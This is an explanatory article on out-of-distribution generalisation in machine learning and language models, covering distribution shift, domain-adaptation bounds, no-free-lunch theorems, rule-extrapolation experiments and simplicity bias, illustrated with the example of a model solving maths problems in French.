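# Out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning and language models

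## The question and the terms it needs

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to answer correctly on kinds of input that were absent or rare in its training data. Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. A program adjusts itself until it gives the right answers on a large set of cases, and people then use it on new cases, which may differ from the old ones in ways nobody planned for. Models handle some of these differences and fail on others, and researchers have no agreed theory for predicting which will happen.

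Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then on secondment to the AI company OpenAI, described an example of successful generalisation in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (March 2024). A language model, a program that produces text, learns to solve maths problems in English, is also trained on some French literature, and then solves maths problems in French. Barak saw no magic in a model solving new English problems after training on other English problems, but he called the French case "something beyond what statistics can tell you about". He meant it as an illustration, and experiments would have to show whether large models really do this without any French maths in their training data.

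Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever thought that current models resemble the first, but even more so. His complaint covers more than out-of-distribution generalisation, and Patel split it into two questions, why models need so much more data than people do and why it is so much harder to teach a model what one wants.

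The two views are compatible, since Barak compares models with what statistical theory guarantees and Sutskever compares them with people. A model can do far better than the theory guarantees and still do much worse than a person. Neither view explains why a model can apply what it has learned to one unfamiliar input but not to another.

### How a language model learns

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually split into several. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation.

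Training uses text that people have already written, so the right continuation is known. At each position, the training program looks up the probability $q$ that the model gave the actual next token and computes a penalty of $-\log q$. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program then shifts the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The largest models had up to a trillion parameters by early 2024, according to MIT Technology Review.

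A model computes its prediction from the input in successive stages called layers. It first turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer then computes a new list for each token from the old one and from the lists of other tokens in the text. The lists at a given layer are the model's representation of the input at that layer. If an English and a French sentence have nearly the same representations at some layer, the later layers will tend to treat them alike, which is why representations come up often in discussions of Barak's example.

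Pretraining is training a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. A company might fine-tune a model on good answers to customers' questions, or on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning, the form of fine-tuning that uses rewards, the model attempts a task and receives a score. As Sutskever describes it in his interview with Patel, the model may take thousands of steps before it produces a solution, a grader scores the solution, and that score is the training signal for every step that led to it. Many of these steps are text, and the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer are called its chain of thought.

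Sutskever also pointed out that developers hardly have to choose pretraining data, because they want everything, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build from an enormous range of possibilities. What a finished model has and has not been trained on therefore depends on both the web and many decisions by its developers.

### What a good test score guarantees

The training distribution, written $P$ here, is the set of probabilities with which different inputs and answers occur in the data a model learns from. Call an input $x$ and its right answer $y$. For a maths problem, $x$ is the question and $y$ the solution. A loss function $\ell$ gives a number for how bad the model's answer $f(x)$ is, and the model's risk is its expected loss:

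$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, risk is the share of answers the model would get wrong in the long run. We cannot compute it exactly, because that would require every case that $P$ could produce. But we can compute the average loss on a sample of $N$ cases, which is called the empirical risk $\hat R(f)$.

Statistics links the two. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, starts from Hoeffding's inequality. If the model is fixed and the $N$ cases come independently from $P$, then

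$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R_P(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 10,000 cases, the chance that the measured error rate is off by two percentage points or more is below one in a thousand.

The catch is the word "fixed". A learning program chooses its model after it has looked at the sample, and among many candidates some may do well on the sample by luck. The remedy for a finite set of candidates is to add up the probabilities of being misled by each. With $|H|$ candidates, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, every one of them has a gap between empirical risk and risk of at most

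$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|)+\log(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With a million candidates, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the gap is at most about three percentage points. The classical versions of this argument are uninformative for large neural networks. Zhao notes that a bound based on counting parameters becomes informative only when there are about as many examples as parameters, while many networks have far more parameters than examples and can fit even arbitrary labels. Developers avoid this problem by testing the finished model on examples kept out of training. Because the model is fixed before the test, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, however large it is.

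This is the ordinary guarantee, and it accounts for the feat that did not surprise Barak. A model that scores well on a sample of unused English problems will score well on more English problems from the same source. But every step of the argument requires the new inputs to come from $P$. Suppose that they come from another distribution $Q$, such as the questions that customers type after release. Zhao writes the risk there as

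$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

The equation holds by definition, since $\Delta$ is the difference in risk between the two distributions. It is still useful because it separates the part of the risk that the guarantee covers from the part that it doesn't. More examples from $P$ improve the estimate of $R_P$ but put no limit on $\Delta$.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a video-game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine, and that test was a sound measure of $R_P$. But it failed disastrously in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned the texture.

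Sutskever suspects that something similar happens in language models, because developers who want good scores on well-known public tests build reinforcement-learning tasks that resemble those tests. This would bring the tests closer to the training distribution and make them a poorer guide to performance on other work. He offered this as a possible explanation for why models that score highly can still introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and then bring back the first.

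### What counts as out of distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an input that the training distribution makes impossible or very improbable. Its opposite is an in-distribution input.

For text, this definition applies to a set $A$ of similar texts, not to an exact sequence of words. $A$ is OOD when $P(A)$ is zero or below a small threshold that the investigator has stated. Almost any full page of prose is a new sequence of words with a minute probability under $P$, so judging exact sequences would make nearly all text OOD. A particular long-division problem in English may be new, for example, even though long division in English is common.

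Someone still has to choose the kinds. Sorting texts by subject alone puts a French equation under maths, which is common in the training data, while sorting by subject and language puts it in a kind with no examples. A claim that a model generalised out of distribution is only as clear as the description of $A$ that comes with it. Such a claim also requires knowledge of the training data, which is difficult in practice. Sutskever remarked that when a model makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the pretraining data happened to support that case less well.

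An OOD input is one case. Distribution shift concerns the whole distribution, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines it simply as a difference between the training and test distributions. Three kinds have standard names, and they come from the two ways of splitting up a joint probability:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so $Q(x)\neq P(x)$, but the right answer to any given input stays the same. A model that learned to summarise newspaper articles and now receives teenagers' text messages faces covariate shift. What makes a summary accurate has not changed, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists unfamiliar vocabulary, style and structure among the causes of language models misreading such inputs. Barak's example is also covariate shift, since seven times eight is 56 in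 either language. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) points out that much of the research on OOD generalisation assumes this kind of shift, and it studies new tasks instead of new inputs. The two are hard to separate in language models, because the instruction that sets the task is part of the input.

In label shift, the proportions of the labels change, but the inputs that go with each label look the same as before. Suppose a firm uses a language model to mark customers' messages as urgent or not, and half of the training messages were urgent. The word "immediately" occurs in 60% of urgent messages and 3% of the others, so 95% of the training messages that contain it are urgent. After release, customers word each kind of message as before, but only one message in a hundred is urgent. Now only 17% of messages containing "immediately" are urgent, and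 a model that still relies on the old proportions raises many false alarms.

Concept shift changes $P(y\mid x)$ itself, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* gives the example of a word that once signalled a negative opinion and then becomes slang for something good. A model that learned the old meaning will misjudge reviews that use the word in its new sense. Concept shift can also occur between places. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different parts of the United States, so the best translation depends on where the reader lives. The same chapter describes an extreme case in which all the labels for cats and dogs swap overnight but the pictures stay the same. This change can't be detected from the pictures alone. A model can therefore fail badly under distribution shift even when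 none of its inputs are OOD.

Zhao cautions that when we call a shift "covariate shift", we assume that $P(y\mid x)$ has not changed, and using the label does not show that it hasn't.

### Rare inputs and impossible inputs

The definition of an OOD input covers both "very improbable" and "impossible" inputs. More data from the same distribution can eventually include the first kind but not the second. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives more than zero probability. A cookery recipe in Latin is improbable in web text but lies inside the support, since somebody has surely written one. A question about the features of a programming language invented after the training data were collected lies, for practical purposes, outside it.

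Under covariate shift there is a standard correction for rare inputs. One can rewrite the risk under $Q$ as an average over the training distribution in which each example counts more or less heavily:

$$R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

If French maths makes up one training document in a million but one request in ten after release, each French maths document gets a weight of about 100,000. That weight is awkwardly large, but a billion training documents would include about a thousand on French maths, and a larger collection would include more. If $P(x)=0$ where $Q(x)>0$, the weight $Q(x)/P(x)$ has no finite value, and there is no training example to apply it to. The method's crucial assumption, according to Dive into Deep Learning, is that everything that appears in use had some chance of appearing in training.

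Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, show how the same boundary arises in next-token training. The average penalty $-\log q(y\mid x)$ equals a constant plus

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. Lowering the penalty therefore pulls the model towards the true probabilities, but only for inputs that $P$ can produce. Elsewhere $P(y\mid x)=P(x,y)/P(x)$ involves a division by zero, and training has no target.

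They illustrated this with 100 very small networks that differed only in their random seed. All of them learned to tell the number 0 from the number 1 correctly, but they gave quite different answers for the values in between, which never occurred in training. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs gave these intermediate values some probability of occurring and made the networks' behaviour on them much more predictable.

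In practice the boundary is less sharp. A kind of input with probability $p$ fails to appear in $N$ independent draws with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in ten billion and $N$ is a billion, the chance that it never appears is about 90%, and the model then has no examples of it to learn from, just as if it were impossible. Müller and colleagues also trained small networks to continue simple step-shaped curves, for which they could calculate the ideal prediction. The networks matched it closely on likely data, but as the data became less likely, though still possible, they began to do something like copying the nearest example. These toy tasks are much simpler than what a large language model does, but the results suggest that predictions can get worse well inside the support.

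According to the same paper, the data gives no direct guidance where $P$ is zero, but the learning method can still influence what a network does there. For example, if a network's design makes it treat an input and a shifted copy of it in the same way, its behaviour on the shifted copy is predictable even where $P$ is zero.

### The empty cell

Barak's example is a special sort of zero. Sort the training documents by language and by subject, and give each group an invented share:

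| | Stories | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | in training (50%) | in training (20%) |
| **French** | in training (30%) | empty (0%) |

French documents make up 30% of this training distribution and maths documents make up 20%. If language and subject were independent, 6% of the documents would be French maths. The actual share is zero, so a maths problem in French lies outside the support, even though the model was trained on plenty of both French and maths.

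A pairing like this, whose parts each appeared in training but never together, is called a held-out combination. It differs from an input that is new in every respect. If the training data contained no French, the whole bottom row would be empty, and the model would have no way to learn what French words mean. Here the model can learn French from the stories and maths from the English problems. It is an open question whether it can combine the two, because the three filled cells do not determine the fourth.

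Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, study a general form of the same layout, in which training covers three blocks of a two-by-two arrangement and the fourth may appear only in the test. They have in mind cases such as a vision system that must recognise a familiar object against a background it has only seen behind other objects, or a robot that must handle a new combination of mass and shape. Covering each factor separately in training is not enough to guarantee performance on the fourth block, so their guarantees also rely on assumptions about how the two factors combine to produce the answer.

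A principle of OOD generalisation would have to supply assumptions of this kind, show that real models and real data satisfy them, and predict results before the test. After the test, a success can easily be explained by saying that the model had grasped the general rule, and a failure by saying that it had not, but an explanation that fits either outcome can't predict which will occur. Predictions are already possible in some mathematical settings. *Into the danger zone* (2026) derives, for certain very smooth functions, how fast the error outside the training distribution shrinks, given the degree of smoothness and the support of the test distribution. Its estimators need an estimate of that support in advance. A comparable principle for the table would use the three filled cells and the training method to predict whether the model will solve maths in French, and on which problems it will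 fail.

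## Why training data alone cannot fix the answer

A model trained on the three filled cells of the table will still reply to a maths problem in French, but the training data do not determine which reply it gives.

1. Training scores a model only on documents that the training distribution can produce.
2. A flexible learning method can represent many models that behave identically on all of those documents and differently on French maths.
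3. These models have the same training error, and the same error on any test set that comes from the training distribution.
4. The method still returns one of them, so something other than fit to the data makes the choice.

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. It may come from the network's design, its starting parameters or the way the training program adjusts those parameters.

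The second step is the one that a sceptic might doubt, so here are two such models, written as rules:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}\text{solve }x & \text{if }x\text{ is a maths problem}\\ \text{continue the story} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}\text{solve }x & \text{if }x\text{ is a maths problem in English}\\ \text{continue the story} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that both write equally good French. A user types "Une boîte contient sept rangées de huit œufs. Combien d'œufs contient-elle ?", which asks how many eggs a box holds in seven rows of eight. Model $f$ replies "cinquante-six". Model $g$ treats the question as the opening of a story and carries on with the farmer who packed the box. With the invented shares from the table, and a loss of 1 for a wrong reply, the difference between their risks is

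$$R_P(g)-R_P(f)=0.5\times 0+0.2\times 0+0.3\times 0+0\times 1=0.$$

Another billion documents from the same distribution would leave it at zero.

The definition of $g$ is only two words longer, and it follows a pattern with no exceptions in the training data, where every French document is a story. We reject $g$ as artificial because we know that sums do not change with the language, but the three filled cells do not contain that fact. A better reason to reject $g$ would be that a real network cannot represent it, or that training never arrives at it. Either may well be true, but it would be a fact about the network and its training program, and so an example of inductive bias.

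There are also far more than two candidates. If the empty cell held just 20 yes-or-no questions, there would be over a million ways to answer them, all compatible with the training data. Networks that differ only in their random seed can learn different answers, as Müller and colleagues' small networks did between 0 and 1.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this observation to all learning methods. David Wolpert proved the best-known version in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as showing that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all possible yes-or-no problems.

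Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some questions, and two questions remain. Their true answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. If the learner predicts yes-no, it scores 50%, 100%, 0% and 50% in the four cases, an average of 50%. Any other prediction has the same average, even one based on a careful study of the earlier answers. The calculation leaves out the questions already seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that leaving them out removes the credit a learner would otherwise get for reproducing its training set.

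The average gives all four cases equal weight, an assumption that critics reject. If every target function (every complete assignment of right answers to inputs) is equally likely, the answers already seen carry no information about the others. Some of these functions make seven times eight 56 in English and an arbitrary number in French. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reports that Wolpert defended the uniform distribution and denied that it was pathological. It also quotes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's objection that people who adopt such a distribution are "a priori certain that the world is irregular". The paper suggests a more basic reply, asking why we should postulate any probability distribution over learning problems at all.

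Goldblum and colleagues quantify the objection. The right answers can be written as a string of bits, and at most one in 1,024 strings of any given length can be described in at least 11 fewer bits. Almost every target function in Wolpert's average is therefore patternless. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the real labels of image datasets and of most of the tabular datasets they tried, which would be practically impossible if those labels were uniformly random.

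This is a good reason not to read the theorem as a prediction that learning will fail. But data alone are still not enough, because anyone who rejects the uniform assumption is asserting that some target functions are likelier than others, and the training answers alone cannot establish that for the unseen cases. Another version of the theorem needs no distribution over problems. Under that version, every learner has at least one task on which it probably does badly while another learner is perfect, though the task may not be one that anyone cares about.

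### A bound on the damage

The theory of domain adaptation, which studies learners that train on one distribution and work on another, replaces the average over all worlds with measurable assumptions. The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the email of current users and then serves a new user. For yes-or-no questions like this one, and in the notation used above, every model $h$ in the set $H$ of models that the learner can choose from satisfies

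$$R_Q(h)\le R_P(h)+\tfrac12\,d(P,Q)+\lambda .$$

$R_Q(h)$ is the target error, here the filter's error rate on the new user's mail, and $R_P(h)$ is the source error, its error rate on the current users' mail. The remaining two terms bound the extra risk $\Delta$, which the ordinary guarantee does not.

The divergence $d$ measures how differently the two distributions expose disagreements between models:

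$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\Big|\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big| .$$

If two filters disagree on 1% of the current users' mail and on 6% of the new user's, the gap is 0.05. If no pair in $H$ has a larger gap, $d$ is twice that, or 0.1. This calculation uses only the messages, so nobody has to mark the new user's mail as spam or not. When $d$ is estimated from a sample, the theorem adds a term that shrinks as the sample grows.

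The last term is the error of the best joint model,

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\big(R_P(h)+R_Q(h)\big).$$

$\lambda$ is small if one filter would work well for everybody, which requires users to broadly agree about what spam is. Measuring $\lambda$ requires right answers from the target, so in practice people usually have to assume it is small.

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the best joint model. When $h$ makes an error on the target, either $h^*$ makes the same error or the two models disagree. The rate of disagreement under $Q$ exceeds the rate under $P$ by at most $d/2$. And when they disagree under $P$, at least one of them is wrong. Together these steps give

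$$R_Q(h)\le R_Q(h^*)+\Pr_Q[h\neq h^*]\le R_Q(h^*)+\Pr_P[h\neq h^*]+\tfrac12 d\le R_Q(h^*)+R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)+\tfrac12 d .$$

With a source error of 2%, a divergence of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 3%, the target error is at most 2 + 5 + 3 = 10%, which is a useful guarantee. If the divergence is 2, its largest possible value, the bound becomes 2 + 100 + 3 = 105%. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so a divergence of 2 means the bound rules out no possible error rate, even when the source error and $\lambda$ are both zero.

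French maths is such a case. To fit the theorem, let the model judge whether a proposed solution is right, and let $Q$ contain only French solutions. Suppose that $H$ contains two models that agree on all training documents but give opposite verdicts on every French solution. They disagree with probability 0 under $P$ and 1 under $Q$, so $d=2$. The bound fails for the same reason the training data could not separate $f$ from $g$.

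The divergence depends on $H$ as well as on the data. If a designer could build a network that had to give the same verdict on a solution in two languages, that pair of models would drop out of $H$ and the bound might become informative. The missing information would then come from the designer rather than the data.

### Why reweighting does not help

Reweighting, the standard correction for covariate shift, cannot separate $f$ from $g$. The training data contains no French maths to weight, and changing the weights on the filled cells, for instance by giving extra weight to English maths and French stories, does not help. Because $f$ and $g$ have equal losses on every training document, their weighted losses are equal under every set of weights.

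*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) sorts distribution shifts by how the training and test supports relate. The training support may equal the test support, contain it, lie inside it, or partly overlap with it. Reweighting suits cases where the training support covers the whole test support. For the other cases, the paper splits the test distribution into parts inside and outside the training support, and uses validation examples from the outside part to handle that part. In Barak's example, this would mean collecting some maths problems in French, with solutions, to supply the combination missing from the training data.

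Reweighting can do harm even where it is feasible. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, construct a pair of tasks whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1. The learner must choose a threshold, answering 1 below it and 0 above it. The training inputs are spread evenly over the whole range, and the right answer is 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 everywhere else. The best threshold is 0.7, which is wrong only on the top tenth of the range. The test inputs, however, all lie between 0.9 and 1. If the right answer there is still 1, the ordinary learner gets every test input wrong, while reweighting moves the threshold to 1 and gets every one right. If the right answer there has changed to 0, the ordinary learner gets every test input right and reweighting gets every one wrong. Both tasks have the same labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs,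 so the learner cannot tell whether to reweight.

### The impossibility result

In that pair of tasks, one version breaks the covariate-shift assumption because the right answer to the same input changes between training and test. The impossibility proof avoids this by interleaving the training and test points on the top tenth, like odd and even house numbers, so that no input occurs in both distributions. The assumption then holds whatever the right answers to the test inputs are.

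The learner can receive any number of labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs. This data is consistent with the correct answers to the test inputs being all 1 or all 0. Any model the learner returns has error rates under these two assignments that add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The theorem is that for every learner and all sample sizes, there is an assignment under which the error is at least 50%, about what random guessing would give, with probability at least one half.

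This holds even though some model is nearly perfect on both distributions, so that $\lambda$ is close to zero. The matching theorem covers the opposite case, where the divergence is small but $\lambda$ is large. In its example, test points labelled 1 are interleaved with training points labelled 0 along the whole line. A threshold model can barely tell the two sets apart, so the divergence is tiny, but no threshold can label both correctly. The earlier bound shows that a small divergence and a small $\lambda$ together guarantee success. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition and is redundant when both hold.

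Barak's example satisfies covariate shift, and $\lambda$ is near zero because $f$ is right in every cell. The example fails only the small-divergence condition. The learner in the theorem also receives test inputs without answers, which in Barak's example would be French maths questions without solutions, but it still has no guarantee. These are worst-case results, in which an adversary picks the answers after seeing the learning method. They show that no method is safe on every assignment of answers, but a method could still succeed on the assignment that holds in our world.

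### Language models with equal loss

In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) say that the argument still applies to large language models, even though they are trained on so much data. Theorists have long studied networks that fit their training data perfectly, to find out which of the many perfect fits also has a low loss on new data from the same distribution. Reizinger and colleagues point out that language models often have a near-minimal loss on new data as well, which they call the saturation regime, following earlier work. They stress that many different models share this minimum.

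Next-token training sets no target for how a model should continue a text whose beginning has zero probability under the training distribution. The continuation can be sensible or absurd without changing the model's average loss.

To demonstrate this, they trained small networks on an artificial language in which every text is some number of $a$'s followed by the same number of $b$'s. Every grammatical text therefore obeys two rules: the numbers of $a$'s and $b$'s are equal, and no $a$ follows a $b$. A prompt, the text that a model has to continue, can break the order rule in a way that no continuation can fix. For example, *abaa* breaks the order rule, but adding two $b$'s still makes the numbers equal. The researchers gave the networks eight-letter prompts that no continuation could make grammatical, and counted how often the completed text had equal numbers of $a$'s and $b$'s.

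Networks given ordinary training produced equal numbers in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 random seeds, while untrained networks never did. A second group, given extra training on broken prompts with unequal completions, scored 0%. A third group, given extra training on broken prompts with equal completions, scored 83%. All three groups had almost the same loss on valid texts (0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199), which shows that networks with a loss of about 0.02 can follow the rule most of the time or never. The second and third groups' scores do not indicate what a network would do unaided, because the extra examples gave them information that ordinary training lacks. The ordinary networks' 43.7% must come from inductive bias, since the loss does not reward it.

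Training data can also leave the answer open when a prompt's probability is tiny but not zero, which is probably the case for many real prompts. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. They start from a simplified statistical model of text, which earlier work had proved can learn in context once the prompt holds enough examples. They then alter the model only on prompts of that form, swapping the probabilities of the two most likely answers so that the wrong one comes first. The combined probability of such prompts shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. If each further example halves it, 20 examples bring it below one in a million. The change in average loss is about as small, so a test of average loss would hardly detect it.

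### Which rule survives when another breaks

If inductive bias determines how a network responds to prompts that break a rule, networks with different architectures should behave differently after the same training. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five architectures and six artificial languages. Each language combined two rules, and each test prompt broke one but still allowed the other to be followed. The paper introduced the term "rule extrapolation" for the ability to follow that remaining rule.

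The designs were a simple linear model, the LSTM, the xLSTM, Mamba and the Transformer. The LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward. The xLSTM is a recent extension of it with a larger memory. Mamba also carries a memory forward but selects what enters it. In the Transformer, the design behind most large language models, each token's representation can draw directly on those of earlier tokens. The figures are the percentages of completed texts that kept the unbroken rule. Chance is the score of a model that picks every token with equal probability.

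| Rule that can still hold | Rule that the prompt breaks | Chance | Linear | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even number of *a*'s | text starts with *b* | 50 | 50 | 86 | 68 | 59 | 45 |
| even number of *a*'s | *b*'s before *a*'s | 50 | 51 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 7 |
| as many *a*'s as *b*'s | *a*'s before *b*'s | 15 | 28 | 38 | 44 | 30 | 66 |
| square brackets pair up and nest | round brackets pair up and nest | 13 | 0 | 54 | 69 | 64 | 98 |
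| equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s | alphabetical order | 0.3 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| square brackets pair up | round brackets pair up | 13 | 0 | 100 | 77 | 68 | 98 |

The row with equal numbers of $a$'s and $b$'s is the clearest evidence. All designs except the linear one followed both rules perfectly on ordinary prompts, with losses of 0.019 to 0.022, but their scores on broken prompts ranged from 30% to 66%. The training texts were the same, so the difference must come from the networks and how they were adjusted.

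The Transformer's poor results with even numbers of $a$'s should be interpreted differently, because it had not reliably learned that rule. It followed the rule on only 39% and 16% of ordinary prompts in the two languages. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this reflects a known weakness of Transformers at telling odd from even.

The table is not a general ranking of designs. The researchers reported the largest rule accuracies and averaged over only five seeds, and the Transformer's 66% varied by 16 points between seeds. The models also always picked the most likely next token. When they instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the LSTM did best, so the preference depends on the whole procedure, including how the model chooses its output.

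When a prompt breaks one of the rules that the training data follow, nothing in the training distribution makes it correct to keep the unbroken rule. Mészáros and colleagues call keeping it rule extrapolation. They regard it as rational, or at least desirable, and propose an ideal learner that extends the simplest explanations of its data. In a pilot study, 14 people found the tasks hard but did better than chance on the two languages they tried.

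Large language models show similar limits on artificial languages. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models one such language, either by fine-tuning or through examples in the prompt, and tested them on five others at increasing distances from it. With both methods, the models did well only on the nearest language.

### A preference and a matching structure

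To explain out-of-distribution success, we have to identify a preference in the learner, because several solutions fit the training data. We also have to identify a structure in the world that matches this preference, because the same preference would fail if the right answers were different. Goldblum and colleagues propose both, arguing that networks favour simple solutions and that real data are mostly simple.

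A learner can pick the wrong rule even when the right one is among the models available to it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compare a learner that reads its entire chain of thought with one that solves each subtask in an isolated context. The two have nearly the same guarantee on the training distribution. The learner that reads everything can represent the right rule, but it can also fit the training data with a shortcut that relies on text outside the current subtask and fails on other distributions. A bias towards simplicity selects the shortcut. Isolation removes the outside text, which helps because the right answer to each subtask does not depend on it.

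For maths in French, it would help a model to prefer treating a sum the same way whatever the language around it, because arithmetic does not vary between languages, although notation sometimes does. In English, "1,500 + 1" is 1,501, but French uses the comma as a decimal point, so in French the answer is two and a half. A model that applied its English habits unchanged would count the eggs correctly but get this sum wrong.

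## The preference for simple solutions

Model $g$, which solves maths problems only when they are in English, has a slightly longer definition than model $f$, which solves them in any language. A learning method that preferred short definitions would choose $f$, which would also solve maths problems in French. Many researchers think that neural networks have a simplicity bias, an inductive bias towards solutions with short descriptions or low complexity. Whether this bias can explain success on OOD inputs depends on how we define simplicity and on whether the simplest solution is also correct outside the training data.

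### Three measures of simplicity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of bits or a model, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If $U$ is a computer that can run any program, and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, then

$$K(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}.$$

A string of a million zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity $K$ because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every object, so experimenters use substitutes such as the size of a compressed file.

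Ray Solomonoff turned short programs into a method of prediction in 1964. Give the computer an endless series of coin tosses as its program, and let $M(x)$ be the probability that its output begins with $x$. Each extra bit makes a program half as likely to come up, so

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|},$$

where we count each program only up to the bit at which $x$ is complete. The probability that $y$ comes next is $M(xy)/M(x)$. Every program that fits the data so far contributes to the prediction, and shorter programs contribute more. This weighting is known as Solomonoff's prior.

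Two-part description length adds the cost of a model's errors to the cost of the model. Imagine that a friend has a list of questions and you want to send the answers in as few bits as possible. You could send a model, followed by whatever corrections it needs. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total as

$$J(p,D)=L(p)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}-\log_2 p(y\mid x).$$

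Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $p$, and the sum is the training penalty over the dataset $D$, measured in bits. Assigning a probability of 0.5 to the right answer adds one bit to the sum. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best model is the one with the smallest total.

The remaining measure involves no programs. It counts the parameter settings that make a network compute a given function. If a network has $N$ parameters, each either $+1$ or $-1$, the share of function $f$ is

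$$V(f)=\frac{\#\{\theta : f_\theta=f\}}{2^N}.$$

For ordinary parameters, which can take any value, $V(f)$ is the probability that random parameters produce $f$. The volume hypothesis is that, among the parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly, those that also do well on new data occupy much more of the parameter space than those that do badly. If this is true, even a training program with no bias of its own would usually find a good solution.

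The measures can disagree. $K$ depends on a programming language, $V$ depends on a network's design, and $J$ depends on the data as well as the model. We can convert a share into a length by assigning $-\log_2 V(f)$ bits to $f$, so that a function with a share of one in 1,024 has a length of 10 bits. But a function with a large share does not necessarily have a short program.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

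Two-part description length makes a prediction about shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but rely on a cue that fails elsewhere. Suppose a network has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so the background is an easy cue. The bird's shape is harder to use but more reliable.

Say that a rule based on the background costs 10 bits to describe and leaves 0.1 bit of error per example, which is what a rule that is wrong about 1.3% of the time would leave. A rule based on shape costs 100 bits and leaves no error. For $N$ photographs the totals are

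$$J_{\text{background}}=10+0.1N,\qquad J_{\text{shape}}=100.$$

With 100 photographs, the background rule costs 20 bits in all and is much the cheaper. With 900 photographs both rules cost 100 bits, and beyond that the shape rule is cheaper. In general, a learner that minimises the total switches from cue A to a more complex cue B at

$$N^*=\frac{L_B-L_A}{e_A-e_B},$$

where $e$ is the error per example in bits.

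Both rules do well on ordinary photographs, but the background rule fails on a duck standing in a field. Two learners with the same preference for short descriptions would therefore give opposite answers to the same OOD input if one were trained on 800 photographs and the other on 1,000.

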